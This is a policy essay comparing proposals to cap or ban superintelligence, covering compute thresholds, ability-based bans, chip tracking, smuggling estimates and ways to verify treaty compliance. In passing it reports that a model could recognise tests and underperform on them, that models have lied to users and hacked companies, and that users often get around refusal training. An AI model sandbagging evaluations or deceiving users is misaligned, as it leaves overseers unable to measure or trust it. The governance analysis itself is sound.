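Plan A appears in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario that its creators call a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it to 2040. They cap AI capability, raise the cap in steps, and pause near the level of the best human experts. The scenario is much less austere than MIRI's. According to a footnote, the average person's real wealth grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, despite severe negotiated limits on AI progress and robot production.

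Aguirre would cap training at 10^27 FLOP and the speed at which a system runs at 10^20 operations per second, the full output of about 100,000 H100s. A language model performs roughly two operations per active weight for each token, which is a word or part of one. A model with 100 billion active weights could produce 500 million tokens a second under the speed cap, enough for 50 million copies each writing somewhat faster than a person reads. The speed cap would limit the very largest systems, but it wouldn't prevent a company from running an enormous workforce of AI researchers on a model it had trained legally.

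| Proposal | What it forbids | What needs approval | What loosens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban ASI Act | Superintelligence; any system with a precursor trait; during the pause, work on systems of 10^25 FLOP or more | After the pause, building, selling or releasing advanced AI | The pause ends when the department has staff and rules; the bans have no end |
| MIRI draft agreement | Training above 10^24 FLOP | Training from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | A solution to the catastrophic risks, potentially after decades |
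| Plan A | AI above an agreed level of capability | Each rise in the ceiling | Governments raise the ceiling in steps, with superintelligence in 2040 |
| Aguirre's caps | Training above 10^27 FLOP; running above 10^20 operations per second | Strong systems below the caps | Governments revise the caps, which may have to fall |

### Ability or computing

A ban on dangerous abilities targets what people fear. Its main weakness is that developers find out what a model can do mostly by training it. They can estimate some abilities before training ends. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from runs that used at most a thousandth of the computing, and any developer can stop a run partway to test the model. But a computer can check the answers to programming problems, while nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity. Officials would have to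 test for skills such as hacking and persuasion, then guess whether those skills together would be enough.

Testing a finished model doesn't settle whether it reaches the forbidden level either, because users keep finding new abilities when they write better prompts or connect the model to other software. Sanders and Casar's summary deals with this by including systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level. This closes an obvious loophole, but it makes a model's legal status depend on modifications nobody has tried yet. Christiano warns that a model could also recognise tests and do worse on them than in use.

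Small changes in the wording of such a definition matter a lot. The sponsors' summary would have banned systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains. In Stan's account of the bill they introduced three weeks later, a system has to beat humans in most domains. An AI as good as a typical professional at most office work could fall under the summary's definition but not the bill's. Neither wording settles whether "human" means an average adult or the best specialist. Language models know more law than most people but less than many lawyers, so the choice could change whether existing systems meet the standard in that domain. A drafter would also have to say how to count domains, for example whether medicine is one domain or fifty.

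A limit on FLOP avoids these questions. For a standard language model, the training computation is about six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training data. A company can calculate this before training starts. An inspector can check it afterward from the number of chips and how long they ran, if the authorities know where the chips are.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for such thresholds in 2024. They argued that training computation is the most suitable first filter for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, because it is related to capability, developers can estimate it early, and outsiders can verify it. But they didn't think computation alone should determine which safety measures a model needs. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at the AI company Cohere, argued the same year that fixed thresholds would probably fail. She thought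 the relation between computation and risk was highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that policymakers overestimated how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale.

The two positions are closer than they look, because much depends on what the law does about models above the threshold. If it only requires testing, the company loses some time and money when a model turns out to be harmless, whereas a ban would prevent that model from being built. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds for the milder purpose, so their argument doesn't by itself justify MIRI's use of one. Scher and colleagues must also assume that avoiding one model that kills everyone justifies losing many harmless ones. Anyone who accepts their view of the danger will probably accept that too.

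Hooker's remedy wouldn't work for a ban either. She suggested tying the threshold to the computing that recent models use, so that it always picks out the biggest. That could keep a testing requirement useful for years, but a ban built the same way would become more permissive whenever companies trained bigger models, which is what the ban is supposed to prevent. A ban's threshold has to stay fixed, or fall as training methods improve.

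Criminal penalties strengthen the case for basing a ban on the number of operations. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. An engineer can know that a planned run will use 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but can't know that the model will turn out to be deceptive. If the law instead banned abilities, and prosecutors had to prove that a company meant to create a forbidden ability, almost any company could claim that the result was unexpected.

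The Ban ASI Act handles this by punishing reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Reason criticises the inclusion of recklessness, but some such rule is hard to avoid in a ban on abilities. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, which is what the bill's sponsors think AI companies are doing. But a jury would have to decide how serious the risk was, and leading researchers' estimates of it differ by a factor of ten or more.

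### Four models under the rules

A frontier model of 2026 is the easiest case. Developers rarely publish how much computation they use for training, but the research group Epoch AI estimated that training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 (2023) and about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). A successor to today's best models would far exceed MIRI's limit and fall under the bill's pause, but outsiders can't tell whether it would exceed Aguirre's cap.

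The proposals' computing thresholds differ widely. DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the MIRI draft agreement would make it illegal to train another model like it. The bill's pause wouldn't cover such a model, because R1 used less than half of 10^25 FLOP, and Aguirre's cap would let a company use 250 times as much as R1 did. If R1 is too dangerous to build again, the bill's pause has a large gap, but if R1 is harmless, MIRI's limit forbids a useful product as a safety margin. Scher and colleagues can accept forbidding a harmless model, because their limit is meant to account for better training methods and their own uncertainty about what is dangerous.

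Biology models are a harder case. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 3 × 10^21 FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate, which is below all of these thresholds. But EvolutionaryScale used 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train ESM3, a model that designs new proteins. Training a new ESM3 would slightly exceed MIRI's limit and so need an exception from the governments, even though a protein model is about as far from a general superintelligence as a large neural network can be.

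The precursor traits could also cover ESM3, for a better reason. A model that designs useful proteins might help somebody design a harmful one, and the bill forbids systems that can help with biological weapons. Whether ESM3 crosses that line depends on how much help counts. EvolutionaryScale removed data on viruses and toxins before training the version it released openly. A ban on abilities would encourage this kind of precaution, but a limit on FLOP would not, because removing the data barely changes the number of operations.

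Aguirre's licensing tiers handle this case most sensibly. They depend on whether a system is highly autonomous, general or intelligent, and the strictest rules apply to systems that are all three. A protein model is very good at one task but is neither general nor autonomous, so it would need only light oversight for the risk of losing control of it. Its possible use in weapons would still need a separate rule.

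Small models that reason at length are the biggest problem for FLOP limits. In January 2025, DeepSeek used answers written by R1 to train a 7.6-billion-weight model built by the Chinese company Alibaba. The model learned to work through a problem in many steps before answering. It solved 55.5 percent of the problems on a hard American school mathematics contest, compared with 9.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which didn't reason at length. Alibaba had trained the original model on about 19 trillion tokens, which works out to nearly 9 × 10^23 FLOP by the rule of six. That is below even MIRI's threshold for a ban, although the training would need approval under MIRI's proposal.

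Long reasoning adds very little to the total. Generating a million tokens with this model takes about 1.5 × 10^16 operations, which an H100 can do in about half a minute. The model could reason all year on one chip without approaching Aguirre's speed cap.

A drafter can close part of this gap by counting the teacher's computation as well as the student's. The small model's total would then include R1's 4 × 10^24 FLOP and exceed MIRI's limit. Even without this rule, a ban on new large models would mean that small models could learn only from today's large models. Small models could still improve through better methods, which is why the MIRI draft agreement also restricts research.

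| Model | Training FLOP | MIRI limit, 10^24 | Bill's pause, 10^25 | Aguirre's cap, 10^27 | Bill's precursor traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor to a 2026 frontier model | Probably above 10^26 | Forbidden | Paused | Uncertain | Almost certainly forbidden |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | Forbidden | Not covered | Allowed | Arguable |
| ESM3 | 1.07 × 10^24 | Just over the limit | Not covered | Allowed | Arguable, because of biological weapons |
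| Small reasoning model | 9 × 10^23 | Needs approval | Not covered | Allowed | Arguable, but less likely |

The answers in the computing columns are clear but sometimes silly. Those in the last column are more relevant, but a court would have to work them out. The speed cap has no column because the cap depends on how many copies somebody runs, not on the model.

### Whether the bill would outlaw today's AI

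Reason argues that the Ban ASI Act would make criminals of the companies that built today's leading models. It bases this on the sponsors' announcement of the bill, in which they said that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list of precursor traits, and a system with any one trait on the list would be illegal.

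The evidence on research is fairly strong. Reason cites a November 2026 estimate by the nonprofit evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Reason points out that it hardly matters whether doubling the pace "greatly" accelerates research, because the bill also covers automating research, without the qualifier "greatly".

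A defence lawyer could reply that automating "the process" of AI research means automating all of it, which no company has done. That reading is possible, but the defence would rest on a single phrase, and the prosecutor could turn to another trait. Models have lied to users and hacked into real companies, so "deceive humans" and the hacking trait would be at least as easy to prove. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems. He is right about the 10^25 threshold, which exempts nearly everything except the largest models, but this doesn't answer the objection to the precursor ban, which has no such threshold in any published account of the bill.

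Reason's charge is therefore correct on the most natural reading of the quoted text. But that reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the bill. The pause is temporary, and companies are supposed to get charters for advanced AI when it ends, yet the department could hardly charter any frontier model if they all have a forbidden trait. A possible solution is that, according to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A company might train a model to refuse to hack, though users who tried to get around such training have often succeeded. Removing the capacity to speed up AI research would be much harder, because that capacity is largely programming skill, which many customers pay for.

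The ban on possession makes this worse. Somebody who had downloaded a capable open-weight model could in principle be breaking the same law as the company that trained it. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the 20-year maximum applies only in some cases. Prosecutors probably wouldn't make charging hobbyists a priority, but a law with such long sentences shouldn't depend on prosecutors choosing to ignore most of the people who break it.

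Reason also objects, less convincingly, that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Every draconian law does that by definition. The problem is the bill's wording, because "could lead to" has almost no limit.

The 1994 federal assault weapons ban in the United States shows the risk of defining a prohibition by a list of traits. It named certain guns and also covered semiautomatic rifles that took a detachable magazine and had at least two listed features, such as a bayonet mount or a flash suppressor. Manufacturers removed the listed features and kept selling very similar rifles. The features were easy to check but had little to do with how many people a rifle could kill. The traits listed in the Ban ASI Act have a lot to do with danger, so a company couldn't easily remove them, but they are much harder to check than a bayonet mount.

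In November 2026, Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the Ban ASI Act, but Reason found that the act mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it. A skinny bill would have to draw a line somewhere between a programmer who accepts a few lines of code from an AI and a company whose models plan and run its experiments, and most AI research in 2026 falls between those extremes.

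A better bill could combine the two approaches. Companies planning to train a model with more than a certain number of FLOP would have to notify the department and test the model at set points during training. The department would publish the tests and passing scores in advance, and a company that skipped a test, cheated on one, or kept training after failing one would be committing a crime. Engineers would know what the law required, and whether training could continue would still depend on what the model could do. Congress would also need a quick way to change the threshold. A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and lets the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition, which takes effect only if Congress approves. Requiring approval protects Congress's authority but would be slow when training methods improve every few months.

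This design can't help with models that are dangerous but small, or with dangers that no test detects. Someone who thinks the first failure could kill everyone may reasonably prefer MIRI's crude compute threshold, because the proposal by Scher and colleagues doesn't require anyone to measure danger correctly, as long as dangerous abilities stay out of reach below 10^24 FLOP.

### When the restrictions would end

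The Ban ASI Act ends its pause once the department has its staff and its rules, and nobody has to show that alignment is any closer to a solution. A president who favoured fast development could shorten the pause by filling the posts quickly and issuing clear but lenient rules, while a president or Senate majority that wanted a longer pause could leave the posts empty. The ban on superintelligence has the opposite problem, because it would remain in force until Congress repealed it, even if researchers solved alignment completely.

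Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry's claims, opposes the bill mainly for this reason. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the country may need a pause, perhaps for years, until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment, and he has called for a federal AI agency since 2023. But he thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. The bill tells the government to seek international agreements, but the American ban wouldn't wait for them. Scher and colleagues, who want a halt far stricter than the bill's pause, estimate that if only America paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

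If a ban ends when experts declare superintelligence safe, companies have a strong reason to find or fund experts who will say so, and to prepare for the day it ends. A permanent ban gives companies less to lobby for and investors less to wait for. But not all the bill's supporters insist on a permanent ban. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer whom Cappelletti quotes as speaking for himself, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

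The MIRI draft agreement is meant to forestall superintelligence until the critical problems of alignment are solved. Scher and colleagues cite a public statement from late 2025 that calls for "broad scientific consensus" on safety and control, and for strong public support. This kind of condition is more sensible than a staffing level, but somebody still has to decide when it is met. Consensus on such a divisive question might never come, and a veto by either superpower could prolong the halt after everyone else was satisfied. Political pressure could also produce a false consensus too early.

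A deeper problem is that, if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that fixes for weak systems may fail on strong ones, research on models below 10^24 FLOP can't by itself show that a superintelligence would be safe. Researchers would need a theory good enough to predict the behaviour of untested systems, somewhat as engineers can calculate whether a bridge will stand before anyone drives across it. No such theory exists for neural networks. This may be why Scher and colleagues speak of decades, and it means that the restrictions they propose could stay in place for a very long time.

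Plan A is more attractive on this point. Raising the ceiling in steps lets researchers study each level of capability before moving to the next, and a pause near the top human level would give them AI systems that could do much of the alignment research. Christiano hopes that AI will help find the answer, and this is most likely to work under such a plan. But the same systems could also automate research on making AI more capable. If one government then broke the agreement, or a company stole a model, superintelligence might follow within months. Scher and colleagues would stop well before that level for this reason.

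The choice between the two plans depends largely on whether near-human AI would help people trying to make superintelligence safe more than it would help people trying to build it first. Plan A looks better if verification can catch cheating within weeks and people can check the alignment research that AI systems produce. Otherwise, MIRI's plan looks better. The 2040 date comes from a scenario in which the plan goes well, so it doesn't show how long a prohibition needs to last. A law that copied the date without the plan's steps would expire whether or not anybody had learned how to control a superintelligence.

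Any plan that ends with permission to build needs an extremely good final test. Suppose that one in five designs submitted for approval is safe, and that the test passes 95 percent of the safe designs and 10 percent of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 submissions, 19 safe designs and 8 unsafe ones would pass, so about 30 percent of the approved designs would be dangerous. If the test passed only 1 percent of unsafe designs, about 4 percent of the approved ones would be dangerous. These numbers are invented, but 4 percent is close to the median risk of 5 percent that AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey. Even the stricter test might therefore leave people facing roughly the danger that led them to ban superintelligence.

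Repeated attempts would weaken the test further. If a company made superficial changes to an unsafe design and submitted it ten times, with an independent 1 percent chance of passing each time, it would have nearly a 10 percent chance of approval. The law would therefore have to limit resubmissions, or require the company to explain why its last design failed and what it had changed.

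## Finding the chips and checking what they are used for

A cap on training fails if a company can train a model at a site the authorities don't know about. The MIRI draft agreement and Plan A deal with this problem in almost the same way. Under both, governments would control new chips from the factory onward, find the chips already sold, put nearly all of them in registered sites, and check what they are used for. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of Plan A's text, explains that because the United States and China don't trust each other, the system has to work even if each tries as hard as it can to cheat.

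### Controlling new production

Very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the main processors, most of them probably in two or three plants. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate production of the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

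Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow each AI chip through manufacture, testing, packaging and assembly until a registered data centre had installed it. They could recognise these chips by their large amount of fast memory and circuits for multiplying matrices, so phone chips could leave the same factory without much trouble. A factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries in the agreement could buy chips fairly freely, but sales of chip-making equipment would need consensus among the leading governments, because a factory would keep supplying its owner for years after the owner left the agreement.

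None of this needs new technology. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years, weigh the vehicles that came out, and X-ray some of them. The method is most likely to fail in China, which has its own supply chain around Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Inspectors would need Beijing's permission to enter those factories, and the government could try to build another factory in secret, though it would struggle without ASML's machines. Inspectors would also have to account for defective chips, so the draft treats a broken chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction.

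Delay makes every later step harder. Epoch AI's *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, chips less than a year old provide about 70 percent of the total, so a government that controlled only new chips would cover most of the world's computing within a year. Scher and colleagues still want to find the old chips, because they think the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. A thousand H100s can exceed the draft's training limit in a month, no matter how many newer chips are monitored.

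### What American rules already require

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026 it loosened the restrictions on Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, officials now decide case by case whether to license sales of these chips to China, instead of presuming refusal. The Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips' performance and security. The US government also takes a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that officials still presume refusal for sending such chips to China from a third country or transferring them within China.

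Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists further conditions, including that sellers must vouch for the physical security of their customers' customers. The blogger thinks these rules go a substantial part of the way to Plan A's, and points out that hardly anybody noticed them. The comparison is fair on paperwork, but the January rules cover only licensed sales to China and Macau, and they mostly apply when the chips change hands. Plan A would register and inspect every factory, major buyer and data centre, require permission for resale, and make operators prove they are running the code they claim to run.

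### Finding the chips that already exist

Big clusters are hard to hide. One H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellite images can show the substations, the transmission lines and the waste heat. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could also visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use similar amounts of power, to make sure that nobody has filled one with chips. Satellite images can also be used to check what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of one site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis with the companies' statements and found inconsistencies.

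An image can show that a building is probably a data centre, but not which chips are inside. To identify the chips and find smaller clusters, officials would rely on compulsory reporting, the sales records of chip and server companies, and interviews with the technicians who install the equipment. Governments could also buy chips from their owners, offer cheap electricity to owners who move their chips to monitored sites, and use undercover officers to catch illegal dealers.

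The table shows the MIRI draft's schedule and how long a cluster of each size would take to reach the draft's two training thresholds. The times are based on the assumption that an H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its top speed in ordinary training.

| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP (needs approval) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (banned above this) | Date for registering all such clusters | Most useful methods inside a country |
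|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Day 1 | Reporting, sales records, satellites |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Day 1 | Reporting, sales records, satellites |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Day 10 | Reporting, sales records, interviews |
| 100 | 3 days | 290 days | Day 100 | Inspections, payments to owners, undercover work |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Year 2 | Reporting, payments to owners, undercover work |

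At that speed, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored does 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second, so it reaches 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^24 in about five years, slightly longer than it would take at half its top speed. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years, because they assume that the owner keeps the chips busier and trains with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast as the usual 16-bit ones. Assuming 8-bit training is optimistic for the trainer but plausible, since DeepSeek has already trained a large model mostly in 8-bit arithmetic. Five years therefore overestimates the safety margin.

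The limit of sixteen chips is a compromise. Hardly any private individuals own that many H100s, and a lower limit would be even harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. The draft's deadlines reflect this difficulty. Its main text gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above sixteen chips, while its appendix allows two years for the smallest. Two years is more realistic, but a cluster of 99 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in less than ten months.

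The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of Plan A, similarly write that about 99 percent of AI computing is in large data centres that their owners could declare. These figures are good evidence that most chips would be easy to find if nobody were hiding them, but much weaker evidence of how many a determined government could conceal. The best evidence on concealment comes from smuggling.

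### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock at that time and roughly a third of China's.

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips have been smuggled into China. The first starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors and journalists say have gone missing, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China who sell illegally imported chips by the amount each one sells. The medians, 530,000 and 700,000, agree fairly well. But the first depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, and Epoch AI considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

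Some individual cases are very large. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that sent many of them on to China. Journalists reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the missing chips went to China. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August over 130 servers and described a senior manager at Nvidia as the central figure.

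The routes often run through companies that look legitimate. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. American officials have reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3 that he believed smuggling was happening and that the supply chain was "complicated and vast". On December 1, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department would require licences for advanced-chip shipments to five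 countries but would exempt some US-based firms.

These cases count against a plan that relies on sales records. If Epoch AI's middle estimate is right, Nvidia's records were wrong or incomplete for about a third of the computing power in China. The smuggled chips alone came to twice the 1.5 percent that the AI Futures Project expects governments to miss worldwide.

Today's chip smugglers have to evade only the American government. Reselling the chips is legal inside China, so dealers there can advertise openly. Under an agreement, the Chinese police would look for the chips too, and they could probably find most of those that private companies had bought. Enforcement would be harder if the Chinese government wanted to keep some chips for itself, because it could find smuggled chips and not report them. American intelligence agencies would then have to notice that China had reported fewer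 chips than had been smuggled in. To do that, they would need to start estimating the size of the black market long before anybody signed the agreement.

### Moving the chips to registered sites

Under the MIRI draft, most large data centres could stay where they are. Sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would get guards, seals and cameras, while clusters of fewer than 1,000 would move to shared buildings. The owners of these clusters would keep their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Each country would submit a register of its chips, listing their location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval, and inspectors could watch the transfer.

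Plan A calls its registered data centres "whitesites" and lets each country send auditors to the other's. Both plans need far more organisation than technology. The United States could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use with compensation, but somebody might first have to build new data centres to house the small clusters.

Military and intelligence sites are the weak point. The MIRI draft would let sensitive sites limit foreign inspectors' physical access and rely more on automatic equipment. Neither superpower's armed forces would be likely to accept anything stricter. But a government that planned to cheat would have a strong incentive to call its project sensitive. The exception is tolerable only if the automatic equipment works at least as well as an inspector, and current equipment does not.

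### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are computing without stealing the owner's secrets. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide this into two tasks, confirming that the work an operator declares is genuine and legal, and confirming that the operator isn't doing any undeclared work. The study draws on 18 expert interviews and proposes six largely independent ways to do both.

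| Method | How it would work | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip records what it runs and vouches for the record | Basic versions exist, but not ones that could resist a state | The maker or owner might tamper with the chip |
| Network taps | Devices on the cables record the data that passes | Still in development | Traffic between chips is very heavy |
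| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare measurements with the declared work | Still in development | Small errors can hide a lot of computing |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Could start now | Staff may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start now | People may lie successfully |
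| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal violations | Already in use | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The MIRI draft would station inspectors at the sites until the devices are ready. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already does something similar, keeping two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant in the United States. A reactor inspector can see and measure much of what matters, but a rack of chips looks the same whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. If inspectors can't tell which it is doing, the draft requires the operator to switch the chips off.

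One cheap precaution is to connect the chips with slow cables. Chips must exchange far more data to train a big model than to answer questions, so slow cables can permit inference while preventing most training. This precaution looked more effective in 2025 than it does now, because reinforcement learning is mostly inference, and chips that generate attempts need to exchange less data than chips that adjust weights. Slow cables would still obstruct the initial large-scale training of a new model, but they might not stop a company from improving one it already had.

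Network taps would give inspectors a record to audit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every data cable that enters or leaves a site. Each tap would compute hashes of the data, which are short strings that would almost certainly change if anybody altered the data. The inspectors would keep the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. An auditor would later pick some of the hashes and demand the matching data, which would go to a secure facility that checks it without revealing it to the auditor. An operator who had deleted or changed that data would fail the test.

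*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, adds a further check in which trusted computers repeat some of the declared work to see whether they get the same result. A small sample can be enough. If an operator has falsified 1 percent of its records and auditors repeat the work behind 300 of them, chosen at random, the chance that all 300 are accurate is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The auditors would therefore catch the operator about 95 percent of the time. This assumes that repeating the work always exposes a false record, which researchers can't yet guarantee. Two chips can give slightly different results for the same computation, and an operator might design a program that appears legitimate when repeated.

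Taps at the edge of a site are the closest to being ready. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that they would cost less than 0.01 percent as much as the data centre itself, because relatively little data passes in and out. Taps on the traffic between chips would reveal more but are much harder to build. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that Plan A's verification hardware would initially cost a few billion dollars and add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre, so money is not the main obstacle.

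Inspectors can't find undeclared work by repeating the declared work. With power meters, they can compare a site's electricity use with their estimate of what the declared work should need, and investigate any excess. A stricter cap requires more accurate measurements. If the estimate for a site of 100,000 H100s could be off by 1 percent, the operator could be secretly using 1,000 of them. Those chips would reach the MIRI limit of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, but would need almost 80 years to reach Aguirre's limit of 10^27.

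Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the MIRI limit. So even if all six of their methods worked, their study wouldn't show that anyone could enforce the MIRI draft against smaller projects.

Devices inside the chip could eventually be the most accurate way to check what it is used for. Existing chips can prove to an outsider that they are genuine Nvidia products with current security updates, according to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, and some can confirm which code is running in a protected part of the chip. But companies designed these features to protect customers from hackers, not to enforce a treaty against a government that owns the chip and can take it apart. Insecure chips might need replacing, and China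 would have to trust features that an American company designed.

Estimates of when the devices will be ready differ. Astral Codex Ten expects Plan A's monitoring technology to take one or two years, although the blogger has recommended grants to organisations developing it and may be inclined to optimism. Scher and colleagues allow two to five years to develop good security features inside chips, and perhaps another year or two to add them to existing chips. Both estimates could be right, because Plan A could begin with devices beside the chip. Baker and colleagues give no date, but they expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers have made substantial progress and tested the designs by attacking them. A government that wanted an agreement in 2027 would therefore have to depend mainly on inspectors, informants and spies.

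Informants could be more useful than they seem, because a secret project needs many people and has to keep all of them quiet. To use invented numbers, suppose 500 people worked on a project and each had a one in a thousand chance of exposing it each year. If they acted independently, the project would have about a 39 percent chance of exposure each year and more than 99 percent over ten years. A government could make the chance much lower by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families. The MIRI draft tries to counter this by offering asylum to informants.

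All these methods are better at finding forbidden training than forbidden inference. Scher and colleagues were not very worried about inference in 2025, because models didn't seem able to advance AI research much. By late 2026 models could do so, as METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic suggests. Inspectors would therefore have to know what people were asking a permitted model and whether the answers would help build a better one.

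### How much a hidden project could do

Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and governments miss 1.5 percent of them, or 300,000 chips. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, those chips could do about 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, roughly twice what Epoch AI thinks xAI used for Grok 4.

The figure of 20 million is out of date. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that companies had sold about that many by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were in operation. If the stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would have reached about 60 million by early December 2026. The missing 1.5 percent would then be 900,000 chips, which could do about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. For comparison, OpenAI had about 386,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

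A single project would be unlikely to get all of these chips, since they would belong to many owners in many countries, so the number that one government could hide matters more. If the 660,000 smuggled chips were a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents. Hiding 1.5 percent of those would give it 30,000 chips, enough for 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. If investigators found none of the smuggled chips, China could use them to do more than 2 × 10^27 FLOP in the same time, about twenty times as much.

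A large project would also need somewhere to put its chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the power demand of 15 million H100-equivalents at more than 10 gigawatts. At that rate, 300,000 of them would need at least 200 megawatts, about 4 percent of what New York City uses. A satellite could easily spot a single site of that size. Many small sites would be harder to see, but they would need more staff and would train a model more slowly, because the chips would have to exchange data over long distances.

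These totals are consistent with Plan A's estimate that a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A run of 10^27 FLOP would produce one model somewhat beyond the largest of 2025. To gain a decisive advantage, the project would have to reach superintelligence, or at least get far ahead of everybody else, which would take many experiments and a great deal of inference as well as the final training run.

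A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* puts the computing needed to build the superintelligence that an AI company creates at the end of *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, at 4 × 10^28 FLOP. Our 300,000 hidden chips would need about ten and a half years to do that much, which closely matches Plan A's estimate. The match is partly luck, because the commenter's figure comes from a story and nobody knows how much computing superintelligence would take. With 900,000 chips, it would take three and a half years.

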